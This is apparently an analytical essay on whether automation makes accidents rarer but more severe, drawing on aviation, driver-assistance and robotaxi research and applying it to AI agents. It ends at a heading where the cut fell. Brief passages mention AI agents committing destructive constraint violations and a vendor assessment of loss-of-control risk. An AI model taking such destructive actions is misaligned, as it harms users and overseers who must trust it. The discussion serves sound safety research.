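# Does Automation Make Accidents Rarer but Worse? The Safety Records of Airliners, Driver Assistance and Robotaxis, and What They Say About AI Agents

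## The question and the terms needed to test it

Automation is the transfer of all or part of a task from a person to a machine. Autopilots have flown airliners for decades, many cars now brake or steer for their drivers, and robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The main safety argument for automation is that it prevents accidents. An old worry is that the remaining accidents are worse, and that some of them would never have happened without automation.

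The latest airline figures seem to fit the worry, though neither of the two organisations reporting them attributes the pattern to automation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's airline traffic, concluded in its safety report on 2025 that risk is "increasingly concentrated in rare but consequential incidents". ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that accidents and fatal accidents had both fallen while deaths had risen, largely because a single crash killed 260 people. ICAO also asks for continued attention to terrain-awareness technology, which is a simple form of automation. One year does not make a trend, and by IATA's own count both the accident rate and the risk of dying fell between 2005 and 2025.

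The suspicion is much older than these figures. Earl Wiener, who began studying pilots and their computers for NASA in the early 1980s, left a list of half-serious laws, which appears in Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013). Number 19 reads: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." His claim now interests people outside aviation because companies have begun to give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions, not only by answering.

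### Frequency, severity, exposure and expected loss

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an accident could happen, such as flights, miles or tasks. Frequency is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, and severity is how much harm an accident does. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity, which gives the expected harm per unit of exposure. If N accidents in E units of exposure do a total harm of H, then frequency is N/E, average severity is H/N, and expected loss is H/E.

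A small example shows why "rarer but worse" settles nothing by itself.

| | Accidents per million trips | Average harm per accident | Expected loss per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| With automation, case A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| With automation, case B | 10 | 15 | 150 |

In both automated cases, accidents are a tenth as frequent but more severe. Total harm halves in case A and rises by half in case B. Automation that cuts accident frequency tenfold increases total harm only if average severity rises more than tenfold.

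Average severity can also rise without any accident becoming worse. Suppose the 100 accidents in the first row consist of 90 mild ones with a harm of 0.5 each and 10 grave ones with a harm of 5.5 each. A device then prevents 80 of the mild accidents and none of the grave ones. The remaining 20 accidents have a total harm of 60, so average severity has tripled from 1 to 3 while expected loss has fallen by 40 per cent. A figure for average severity therefore means little without the number of grave accidents per unit of exposure.

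All of these quantities depend on what people count. Airlines and their regulators usually count accidents per million flights. This suits flying because accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a rate per mile would make long flights look safer. Measures of death vary more. IATA (2026) explains in the notes to its March press release that its "fatality risk" takes the share of people on board who died in each accident and adds up those shares per million flights. A crash that kills everyone in a 20-seat aircraft therefore counts as much as one that kills everyone in a 300-seat aircraft, and deaths on the ground do not count. ICAO's fatality rate is the number of deaths per billion passengers, so the larger crash counts fifteen times as much. IATA's measure is the better guide to the danger of boarding a flight, and ICAO's to the number of people killed. Dividing IATA's fatality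 risk by its accident rate gives the average share of occupants killed per accident, which is a measure of severity.

Inflation has lowered the threshold for what IATA counts as an accident. Damage to an aircraft must exceed $1 million or 10 per cent of its insured hull value, whichever is lower, and IATA has not adjusted its criteria for inflation since 2005. Milder damage now qualifies, which raises accident frequency and lowers average severity even if flying itself has not changed. Organisations also use different counting rules, so IATA recorded 51 accidents in 2025 while ICAO recorded 85.

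Expected loss also has a weakness, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal whenever probability times consequence is the same for both. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists each scenario with its probability and damage, sorts the list by damage, and adds up the probabilities from the worst scenario down. This produces a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole curve rather than its average. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition, because a risk-averse decision maker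 gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does. A cautious regulator could therefore have good reason to refuse a system that lowers expected loss.

The simple product is still used in some research on AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as one minus the product of the share of tasks in which it violates a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and the average severity of those violations. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who had argued against taking it as the definition of risk. They keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide the case of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest. Their severity scale is a weaker choice. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a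 medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so the worst violation weighs only four times as much as the mildest. An agent that violates its constraints less than a quarter as often as its predecessor must therefore score as safer, however severe its remaining violations are, so the scale could never register case B in the table.

### Three claims

The worry about automation contains three claims that people often run together.

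The severity claim is that the accidents remaining after automation are worse on average than those before it. A higher average harm per accident in automated operation than in comparable manual operation would confirm the claim, and an equal or lower average would refute it. A higher average would not show that automation had made anything worse, because a device that stopped only mild accidents would also raise the average. Showing that would require evidence that grave accidents had become more frequent.

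The new-failure claim is that automation adds kinds of accident that did not exist before. Wiener's seventeenth law is a version of it: "Every device creates its own opportunity for human error." This is the easiest of the three claims to confirm, because one well-investigated accident is enough if the chain of causes runs through the automation and could not have run without it, as when a car brakes hard by itself for an obstacle that is not there. The claim is nearly impossible to refute, because the next new failure may not have happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a line labelled "other" to the list of scenarios, for everything the analyst has not thought of. A clean record can lower the probability on that line, but never to zero. If 100 million trips pass without a given type of accident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 million at 95 per cent confidence.

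The net-harm claim is that the added failures cancel the gain, so expected loss does not fall. Wiener's law 29 is a resigned version of this idea: whoever solves a problem usually creates another, and can only hope that the new one is less critical. To confirm the claim, a researcher would have to find that expected loss over comparable exposure is at least as high with automation as without it. Most of the difficulty is in making the exposure comparable. If drivers switch on an assistance system mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rare anyway, the system will look safer than it is. Airline training and safety management improved over the same decades that airliners gained computers, so a simple before-and-after comparison credits the computers with too much of the improvement.

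Rare disasters make the net-harm claim hard to refute as well. Suppose automation prevents one death in every two million trips but introduces a fleet-wide fault, a defect in every copy of the system, that kills 1,000 people once in a billion trips. The fault causes an average of one death per million trips, twice as many as automation prevents, so the net-harm claim is true. Yet a record of 100 million trips has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such disaster, and an analyst would then see only the lives saved. The amount of exposure needed to show that a system is safe therefore depends on how bad its worst plausible failure is.

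Any one of the claims may hold without the others. Automation could bring new kinds of accident and still halve the number of deaths. It could also cause enough extra minor crashes to fail the net-harm test while severity stayed the same.

### Four kinds of automation

"Automation" covers machines with very different jobs, from showing information to choosing and carrying out actions. Researchers call the share of a task that the machine does the degree of automation. As that share grows, the person has a smaller part in preventing accidents.

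Some devices only warn, such as the terrain warning system that alerts an airliner's crew when the flight path leads towards the ground, or a car's forward collision warning. Others, such as automatic emergency braking, intervene briefly and then leave the person in charge. Supervised automation, such as an airliner's autopilot or Tesla's Autopilot, performs the task continuously while a person must watch it and step in when needed. Other systems perform the task alone, as a robotaxi does within its service area. Supervised automation depends on the takeover, the moment when a person must resume control, possibly after a long time with nothing to do.

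*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the standard six-level scale for cars. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains the scale in plain language. At Levels 0 to 2 the person drives, with at most momentary help at Level 0, continuous help with either steering or speed at Level 1, and continuous help with both at Level 2. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. The system needs no human driver within limited areas at Level 4 and on all roads at Level 5.

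Two details of the SAE scale affect how to read crash statistics. First, SAE does not count warnings and emergency braking as driving automation because they do not perform the driving task on a sustained basis. NHTSA files them under Level 0, and a search for "driving automation" alone will miss them. Second, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment and the role its designers gave the person. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged therefore still counts as the driver, and a crash under Level 2 is recorded as a crash under supervised automation even when nobody was supervising.

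### Why aircraft and cars

People who ask about AI agents turn to aircraft and cars because those fields have counted both accidents and exposure, and have investigated many of the accidents in public. No comparable record exists for agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that AI operators rarely record exposure, such as miles, task-hours or tool calls, so a count of AI failures is not a rate. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry because certification in those fields limits the severity of failures, whereas tests of agents mostly report an average success rate. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as more capable and more autonomous in use than any before it. It put the overall risk at "very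 low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic compares this to the way a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, an analogy repeated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The analogy extends to AI the claim that automation makes accidents rarer but worse, though very little accident data supports that so far.

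No single kind of evidence from transport can settle all three claims. Theories of how people work with machines give reasons to expect rarer and worse failures, but not an estimate of how large the effect is. Simulator experiments measure how well people monitor automation and handle a takeover, but involve no real casualties. Accident statistics for whole fleets show frequency and severity, but they mix the effects of automation with those of everything else that changed over the same years. Comparisons of aircraft or cars with and without a particular device, and of robotaxis with human drivers on comparable roads, are the closest test of the net-harm claim. Investigations of single accidents can prove the new-failure claim but reveal almost nothing about how often such failures happen. Most public evidence about AI agents in use resembles these investigations but is less thorough than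 an air-accident inquiry, so Pan and colleagues use AI incident reports to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

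## Theories of why automation could make failures rarer and worse

Most explanations of how automation could make failures worse start with the person it leaves in charge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic version. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep a continuous industrial process within limits, and took further examples from cockpits. Her argument has five premises:

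1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they cannot, which tend to be the abnormal and difficult ones.
2. Skills fade without use. An operator who once adjusted the process smoothly starts to overshoot, and unused knowledge is slow to come back.
3. A person who only watches lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing.
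4. Nobody can watch for rare events for long. Vigilance experiments put the limit at about half an hour.
5. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

The conclusion is that people perform worst at the moment when the plant depends on them most.

The premises about skill and attention rest on experiments and are hard to dispute. The premise about leftover tasks is less secure, because it describes a habit that designers can change. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She recommended that the plant shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and failure would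 be unacceptable, she advised against building the plant. The research she cited on workload was mixed. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot.

The claim about new failures follows most directly of the three. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. An operator making the same corrections by hand would have a better chance of noticing it. Bainbridge also counted designers' errors as a major source of trouble.

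These theories only partly support the claim that automation makes failures worse. Automation can hide a fault until it has grown, and an operator who is out of practice handles it less well, so the same emergency could end worse than before. But average severity also rises if automation prevents only the milder failures, even when no emergency ends worse. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare how the same emergency ends with and without automation.

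Bainbridge did not estimate how often any of this happens, so it does not follow that automation does more harm than good. She said that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand, and she also feared that later operators would never acquire the skills the plants depended on. If she was right, some of the harm from automation appears years after it is introduced, so a good safety record in the first decade is weaker evidence than it looks.

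### The lumberjack hypothesis

The human-factors researcher Christopher Wickens and several colleagues proposed an account of how the problem grows as the machine takes over more of the task, which Bainbridge had not worked out. They call it the lumberjack hypothesis: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) starts from the idea that automation helps when it works but can fail, and that people may then respond badly. It then adds that a higher degree of automation brings both a greater benefit in normal operation and a greater loss in a failure.

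In this scheme, the degree of automation rises when the machine does more within one stage of the work or moves on to a later stage, such as from assessing the situation to deciding what to do. A collision aid for pilots might display all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. At a higher degree, it might suggest a climb or a left turn, or order a climb.

Wickens gives several reasons for the poor response. People stop checking a system that has always worked. They also understand a situation less well when they have not been acting in it themselves, and their manual skills decay. The response is worst at the first failure, because people don't expect it. High reliability adds to this problem, because if a system fails once in ten million trips, almost everyone who experiences a failure is doing so for the first time.

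The lumberjack hypothesis concerns only how much a higher degree of automation helps on normal trips and how much it hurts when the automation fails. Whether it does net harm also depends on how often the automation fails. Let r be the share of trips with a failure, g the harm that the higher degree prevents on each normal trip, and c the extra harm it causes on each trip with a failure. If r is the same at both degrees, the higher one lowers expected harm when (1 − r) × g is greater than r × c, which means r must be below g/(g + c). If c is 999 times g, for example, the automation must fail on fewer than one trip in 1,000. In practice r may change as well, since a machine that does more has more ways to fail but may also be better engineered.

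The hypothesis depends on the new-failure claim because it concerns accidents that begin with the automation failing. The severity claim also requires those accidents to be worse, on average, than the ones automation prevents. If operators used to recover from nine failures in ten and now recover from five in ten, the same number of failures causes five times as many accidents, but each accident may be no worse than before.

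Wickens doubts that the tradeoff is fixed. If people respond badly because they cannot see what the machine is doing, a display that shows this should improve their response to failures without reducing the everyday benefit of automation. He reports that for people with air traffic control experience, such a display removed much of the drop in performance when the automation first failed. A better display would help less with lost manual skill, and it would not help a person who is not looking at it.

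### Amalberti and the last accidents

The French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti approached the question from very safe industries. His 2001 paper *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* concerns systems with about one disaster per ten million operations. Few activities come close. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, put civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways at better than one catastrophe per million exposures, and surgery at almost one fatal adverse event per 10,000. Automation is only one of the measures that make a system this safe, alongside rules, training and standard procedures, so the argument covers more than automation:

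1. A system becomes very safe by eliminating the accidents that have one recognisable cause.
2. The accidents that remain need several conditions to coincide, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone.
3. Staff report breakdowns and errors, so their reports miss these conditions.
4. The rules that made the system safe also keep staff away from difficult situations, and they lose the habit of improvising.

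The conclusion is that the remaining disasters come without warning and people are poorly prepared for them. The fourth premise comes from Amalberti's *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* (2013), which attributes the remaining accidents largely to the system having become too rigid.

Like Amalberti, the United Nations labour agency (ILO) holds in its encyclopaedia of occupational safety that an accident in a safe workplace requires several exceptional conditions at once. Dekker goes further in *Why we need new accident models*, arguing that in very safe systems normal work precedes accidents. His example is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after a tail mechanism wore out. Over the years, the interval between greasings had grown from about 300 flying hours to about 2,550 in small steps that each seemed reasonable, and people don't file incident reports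 about work they are supposed to do.

Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, examined Amalberti's concerns using data from Norwegian railways between 1962 and 2011. Accidents of all kinds fell by more than 80 per cent per train-kilometre. There were 14 fatal collisions, derailments and crashes into fixed objects in the first 15 years, and two in the last 15. But each period included one disaster, with 27 deaths in 1975 and 19 in 2000. The average number of deaths per fatal accident therefore rose, but the trend was far from statistically significant and probably owed much to the crash in 2000. Two disasters in fifty years are too few to distinguish a real increase in severity from chance. Elvik and Voll's estimate of expected deaths from such accidents in 2011 ranges from 0.33 to 1.01, depending on whether they use the median, the mean or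 the trend for deaths per accident.

Their findings on incident reports are also ambiguous. Reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011 without a matching rise in accidents, as one would expect if small incidents had stopped predicting disasters. But this is partly because safeguards keep incidents from becoming accidents. Trains passed a stop signal nearly 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty, and no such event had led to a collision since 2000. On most lines automatic brakes stop the train, and as a backup a traffic manager can telephone the driver or cut the power.

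Incident counts can also mislead because people don't report incidents. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). It also cites research that found passengers were more likely to die on airlines that reported fewer incidents. Dekker and Pitzer take this as evidence that incidents and accidents have different causes. But they also describe organisations that reward staff for suppressing bad news, where a low count may only mean that people are hiding their mistakes. A low count is poor evidence of safety under either explanation, but under-reporting would not make the accidents themselves unusual.

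Amalberti's argument supports the new-failure claim when the safety measure itself contributes to the accident. The 2005 paper gives the example of blood donation, where stricter rules cut the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from a transfusion tenfold but excluded so many donors that there may be no blood for a patient in traumatic shock.

When Amalberti says accidents get worse, he mostly means that they do more damage to the firm, so the severity claim does not follow. He writes that a disaster in a system with a reputation for safety harms the firm's image far more than the same accident would have in earlier years, and can even destroy it. Amalberti and colleagues likewise argue that accidents in very safe systems become intolerable because of their cost and consequences rather than their frequency and severity, and that people give more weight to many deaths at once than to the same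 number spread out. An airline could therefore face a worse crisis than in the past, even if a crash killed no more people than earlier ones did.

### The case against a tradeoff

None of these arguments implies that automation increases total harm, and there are good reasons to doubt that failures must get worse as they get rarer.

One reason is that a protective device can remove the most lethal accidents first. In the earlier example of 90 mild accidents and ten grave ones, preventing eight of the grave ones and none of the mild ones lowers average severity from 1 to about 0.6 and expected loss by 44 per cent. The effect on severity therefore depends largely on why engineers added the automation. Bainbridge's premise about leftover tasks fits machines that take over routine work, because routine work is the easiest to specify. A terrain warning system, by contrast, exists to prevent one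 especially deadly kind of crash.

Bainbridge's argument and the lumberjack hypothesis both depend on a person having to take over, so they lose most of their force when a system never hands over control. Bainbridge accepted this when she recommended automatic shut-down, but only where stopping is simple and inexpensive, and she gave an aircraft in the air as a case where it is not. A robotaxi can usually pull over, although a stationary car can be a hazard too. Removing the takeover doesn't remove designers' errors, so it weakens the severity claim more than the claim that automation creates new failures.

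Removing the person also removes a layer of protection. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, observes that designed safety components block most failures at the start, and that practitioners stop most of those that get further. Whether a system is safer with a person watching it therefore depends on how many failures that person catches and how many they cause, and no theory can supply those numbers.

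Layered protection can make accidents both rarer and less severe. If each of three independent barriers lets through one hazard in ten, one in 1,000 gets past all three. A barrier that fails to prevent an accident may still soften it. For example, if automatic braking slows a car from 60 to 30 kilometres per hour before impact, the car hits with a quarter of the energy.

People may relax behind the barriers, which is the usual objection, but that alone is unlikely to cancel the gain. A Norwegian train driver quoted by Elvik and Voll admitted to sometimes relying on the brakes of automatic train control (ATC): "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". Suppose a driver misses one stop signal in 1,000, and the railway adds automatic brakes that fail once in 1,000 uses. Even if the driver then becomes ten times as careless, trains run past stop signals unchecked 100 times less often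 than before. The driver would have to miss every signal to cancel the whole gain.

That calculation assumes that the driver's lapses and the brakes' failures are independent, and the case for layers depends on that assumption. Dekker and Pitzer argue that protective structures create new vulnerabilities through unexpected interactions. On the Norwegian railways in 1993, for example, a driver set off in a heavy locomotive without releasing the parking brake, which is there to stop trains from rolling away. After about ten kilometres he noticed smoke, stopped, and got out and released the brake. The locomotive then rolled away backwards without him and hit a local train, killing several people.

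## Experiments on monitoring and takeover in cockpits and cars

Experimenters can make the same automation fail at the same moment for many people and compare how they cope, which accident records don't allow. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test the lumberjack hypothesis, that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as controlling a simulated plant, planning routes for drones or keeping aircraft apart.

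Few of the original reports gave the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings:

1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.
3. They calculated Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also did better. It runs from +1 (always better) to −1 (always worse).
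4. They averaged tau across the experiments.

In an experiment with manual, partly automated and highly automated conditions, tau is 1 if performance improves with each increase in automation, and 0.82 if the two automated conditions do equally well and both beat the manual one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
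| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and how that state is likely to change. All three averages are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the two negative ones are weaker. With more automation, performance after a breakdown got worse in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of 11, did not change in four and rose in two.

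These numbers show the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, but not its size. A correlation of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. An aid that slowed its users by half a second would score the same as one that made them lose the aircraft, as long as both differences were significant.

The tradeoff looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. There the correlation with performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that choosing the actions keeps people following the situation. They concluded that designers who worry about breakdowns should leave people some part in the decisions. But judging by the individual experiments' scores, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90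 is probably an average of two results.

### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of those four, only one, with air traffic controllers, had a score for performance after a breakdown, and the score was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear power plants, doubted that results from people with a few hours' training would hold for professionals doing complex work.

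They then tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves using a computerised procedure system, which the experimenters set to four degrees of automation. One valve stuck open, and later disturbances made it urgent to close a backup valve. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither the crews' workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably.

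Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the procedure system had never failed. A valve had failed, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured performance in normal operation, which left half of the supposed tradeoff untested. The study had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. Its awareness test asked operators which readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack hypothesis. Wickens and Onnasch's group accepted that the 2014 analysis had little data from real operators in realistic settings, and called the question open.

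The objection about the valve is right, but it makes the nuclear experiment more useful for judging whether automation makes accidents worse. The emergency began in the plant and would have happened with or without the procedure system, so the experiment compared the same emergency under more and less automation. The crews with more automation did no worse, although eight crews are too few to rule out a modest effect. The pooled experiments mostly concern a different event, in which the automation fails and a person has to take over its work, so both results could be true.

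The argument resumed in 2024, in a journal issue about what should count as an automation failure. One critic accepted a fault in the underlying plant as a fair test, because many real failures are like that, but objected that every crew met a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so only the first could have surprised them. The two nuclear researchers answered that each scenario combined the valve with a different disturbance, and that some crews never found the simple solution. They had also repeated the analysis with two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance. Another contributor noted that a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, and recommended statistical methods that can compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none.

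Newer experiments have used students again. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. Half had an aid that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the student to decide whether they would come too close. The other half had a system that resolved such conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with a missed conflict, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they dealt with. A delay of that size is harmless with minutes to spare but could be fatal with less time.

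In another experiment at the University of Western Australia, a modest highlighting aid was more dangerous to lose than an automatic resolver, which the lumberjack hypothesis does not predict. Each of the 192 participants experienced one failure. Those who had only the highlighting aid were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure than those who had only the resolver. They seem to have relied on the highlights to direct their attention. Participants who had both aids and lost only the resolver noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolver alone.

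### What airline pilots keep and lose

Bainbridge expected that operators who had stopped practising would lose their smooth touch at the controls. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots mostly keep it. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. Only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions, against one of 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant.

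They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. The flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new step of the route. Without it, seven of the 16 pilots misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, and most of those seven were off by at least three nautical miles or flew well to one side of the point. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one flew the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error.

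The researchers also turned off the warnings that report faulty instruments and then introduced faults. When they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning signalled that the wings were close to losing lift. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said their airline training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

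This pattern is bad for handling rare emergencies, because when the automation can't deal with one, the crew usually has to diagnose it before they can fly out of it. The study doesn't prove that automation caused the weakness, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft, and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, or about 30 per cent of the variation between pilots) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and so lost the habit of doing it themselves. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker ones may simply have been more easily distracted.

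The second pilot in the simulator worked for the experimenters and offered no advice, whereas a real colleague might have noticed a wrong heading or a faulty altimeter, so the results look worse than they would on a normal flight. But all 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments before they moved to automated airliners, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for pilots who train differently. In other simulator tests, an examiner judged a significant proportion of airline pilots to be poor at manual flying, and recent practice predicted their performance better than long experience did.

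### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

A car driver may have only seconds to take over, and has far less training than a pilot. Trent Victor, a safety researcher at Volvo Cars, and several colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 people to see what drivers do in those seconds, and reported them in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, analyses two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail.

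The drivers sat in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. They followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. They had instructions to supervise the car as if they were driving, and a warning that it might not respond to objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about 60 metres ahead, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The driver had about three seconds to react, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

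Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the rest. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

Afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They had seen the object and been told in advance that the system might not handle it, but they waited for the car to respond. This is good evidence, at least on a test track, that automation can cause new kinds of failure, because drivers don't expect an ordinary car to steer itself around an obstacle. It also casts doubt on safeguards that check only where drivers are looking or whether they are holding the wheel. Monitoring drivers' attention may still help, since 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid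 little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

All of the drivers who crashed said they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation. Pipkorn and colleagues link high trust to late responses, but the drivers rated their trust afterwards, when those who had crashed had an obvious reason to say they had relied on the car. Griffiths and colleagues, by contrast, asked about trust before each failure and found that students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. Trust may help when it comes from knowing what a system can do and hurt when it doesn't, but these experiments can't distinguish the two cases.

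### Takeover times

Many other driving experiments measure takeover time, the interval between a driver needing to resume control and doing so. In most of them the car asks the driver to take over, which the Volvo did not do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That fits the idea that the first failure is the hardest, and it means that experiments with repeated takeovers make drivers seem faster than they would be the first time. Age had no consistent effect.

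Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers who have more time before they reach the hazard usually take longer to resume control and then drive better. A car maker that judged its system by takeover time alone could therefore prefer a design that gives drivers less time, even though they drive worse after taking over.

Average takeover times also don't show the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. The mean and the spread of takeover times rise together, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to have some drivers who are much slower still. Martens and Zhang, who also worked on the pooled analysis, describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). At 70 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes two seconds longer than average travels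 almost 40 metres further before acting, which is most of the distance that the drivers on the Volvo track had.

### Why experiments cannot settle the net-harm claim

These experiments give fair support to the idea that people handle some automation failures badly. They cannot show how often such failures happen in real use, because the experimenters set the failure rate. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation missed one conflict in five, or one every 15 minutes. On the Volvo track, every driver met an obstacle within half an hour.

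In the Volvo researchers' experiment, 28 per cent of drivers hit the obstacle. All 76 were using the automation, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have crashed driving by hand, and it doesn't measure how often drivers meet such obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent would have crashed driving by hand. Automation would then add 23 crashes for every 100 such obstacles. If drivers met one every million miles, that would be 0.23 extra crashes per million miles, and the system would have to prevent at least that many crashes of other kinds to break even. If they met one every 100 million miles, it would have to prevent only a hundredth as many.

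Laboratory results may also be either too pessimistic or too optimistic. People in a simulator know that nobody will be hurt, which may make them careless. They also know that researchers are watching and probably expect something to happen, which may make them unusually alert. Half an hour with a new system is very different from a year of commuting with it. Across 36 papers on takeovers, simpler experiments in basic simulators, with nothing to distract the driver, were associated with shorter takeover times and fewer crashes, so the easiest experiments to run may also give the most reassuring results.

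These studies support the claim that automation makes accidents worse less strongly than the claim that it creates new kinds of failure. The Volvo researchers recorded whether the car hit the object, but not how hard. Late braking leads to a faster impact, so crashes after a failed takeover could well be worse than those of an alert driver, but test collisions with a garbage bag don't show how many people would have died.

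## Airline accident statistics since 1959

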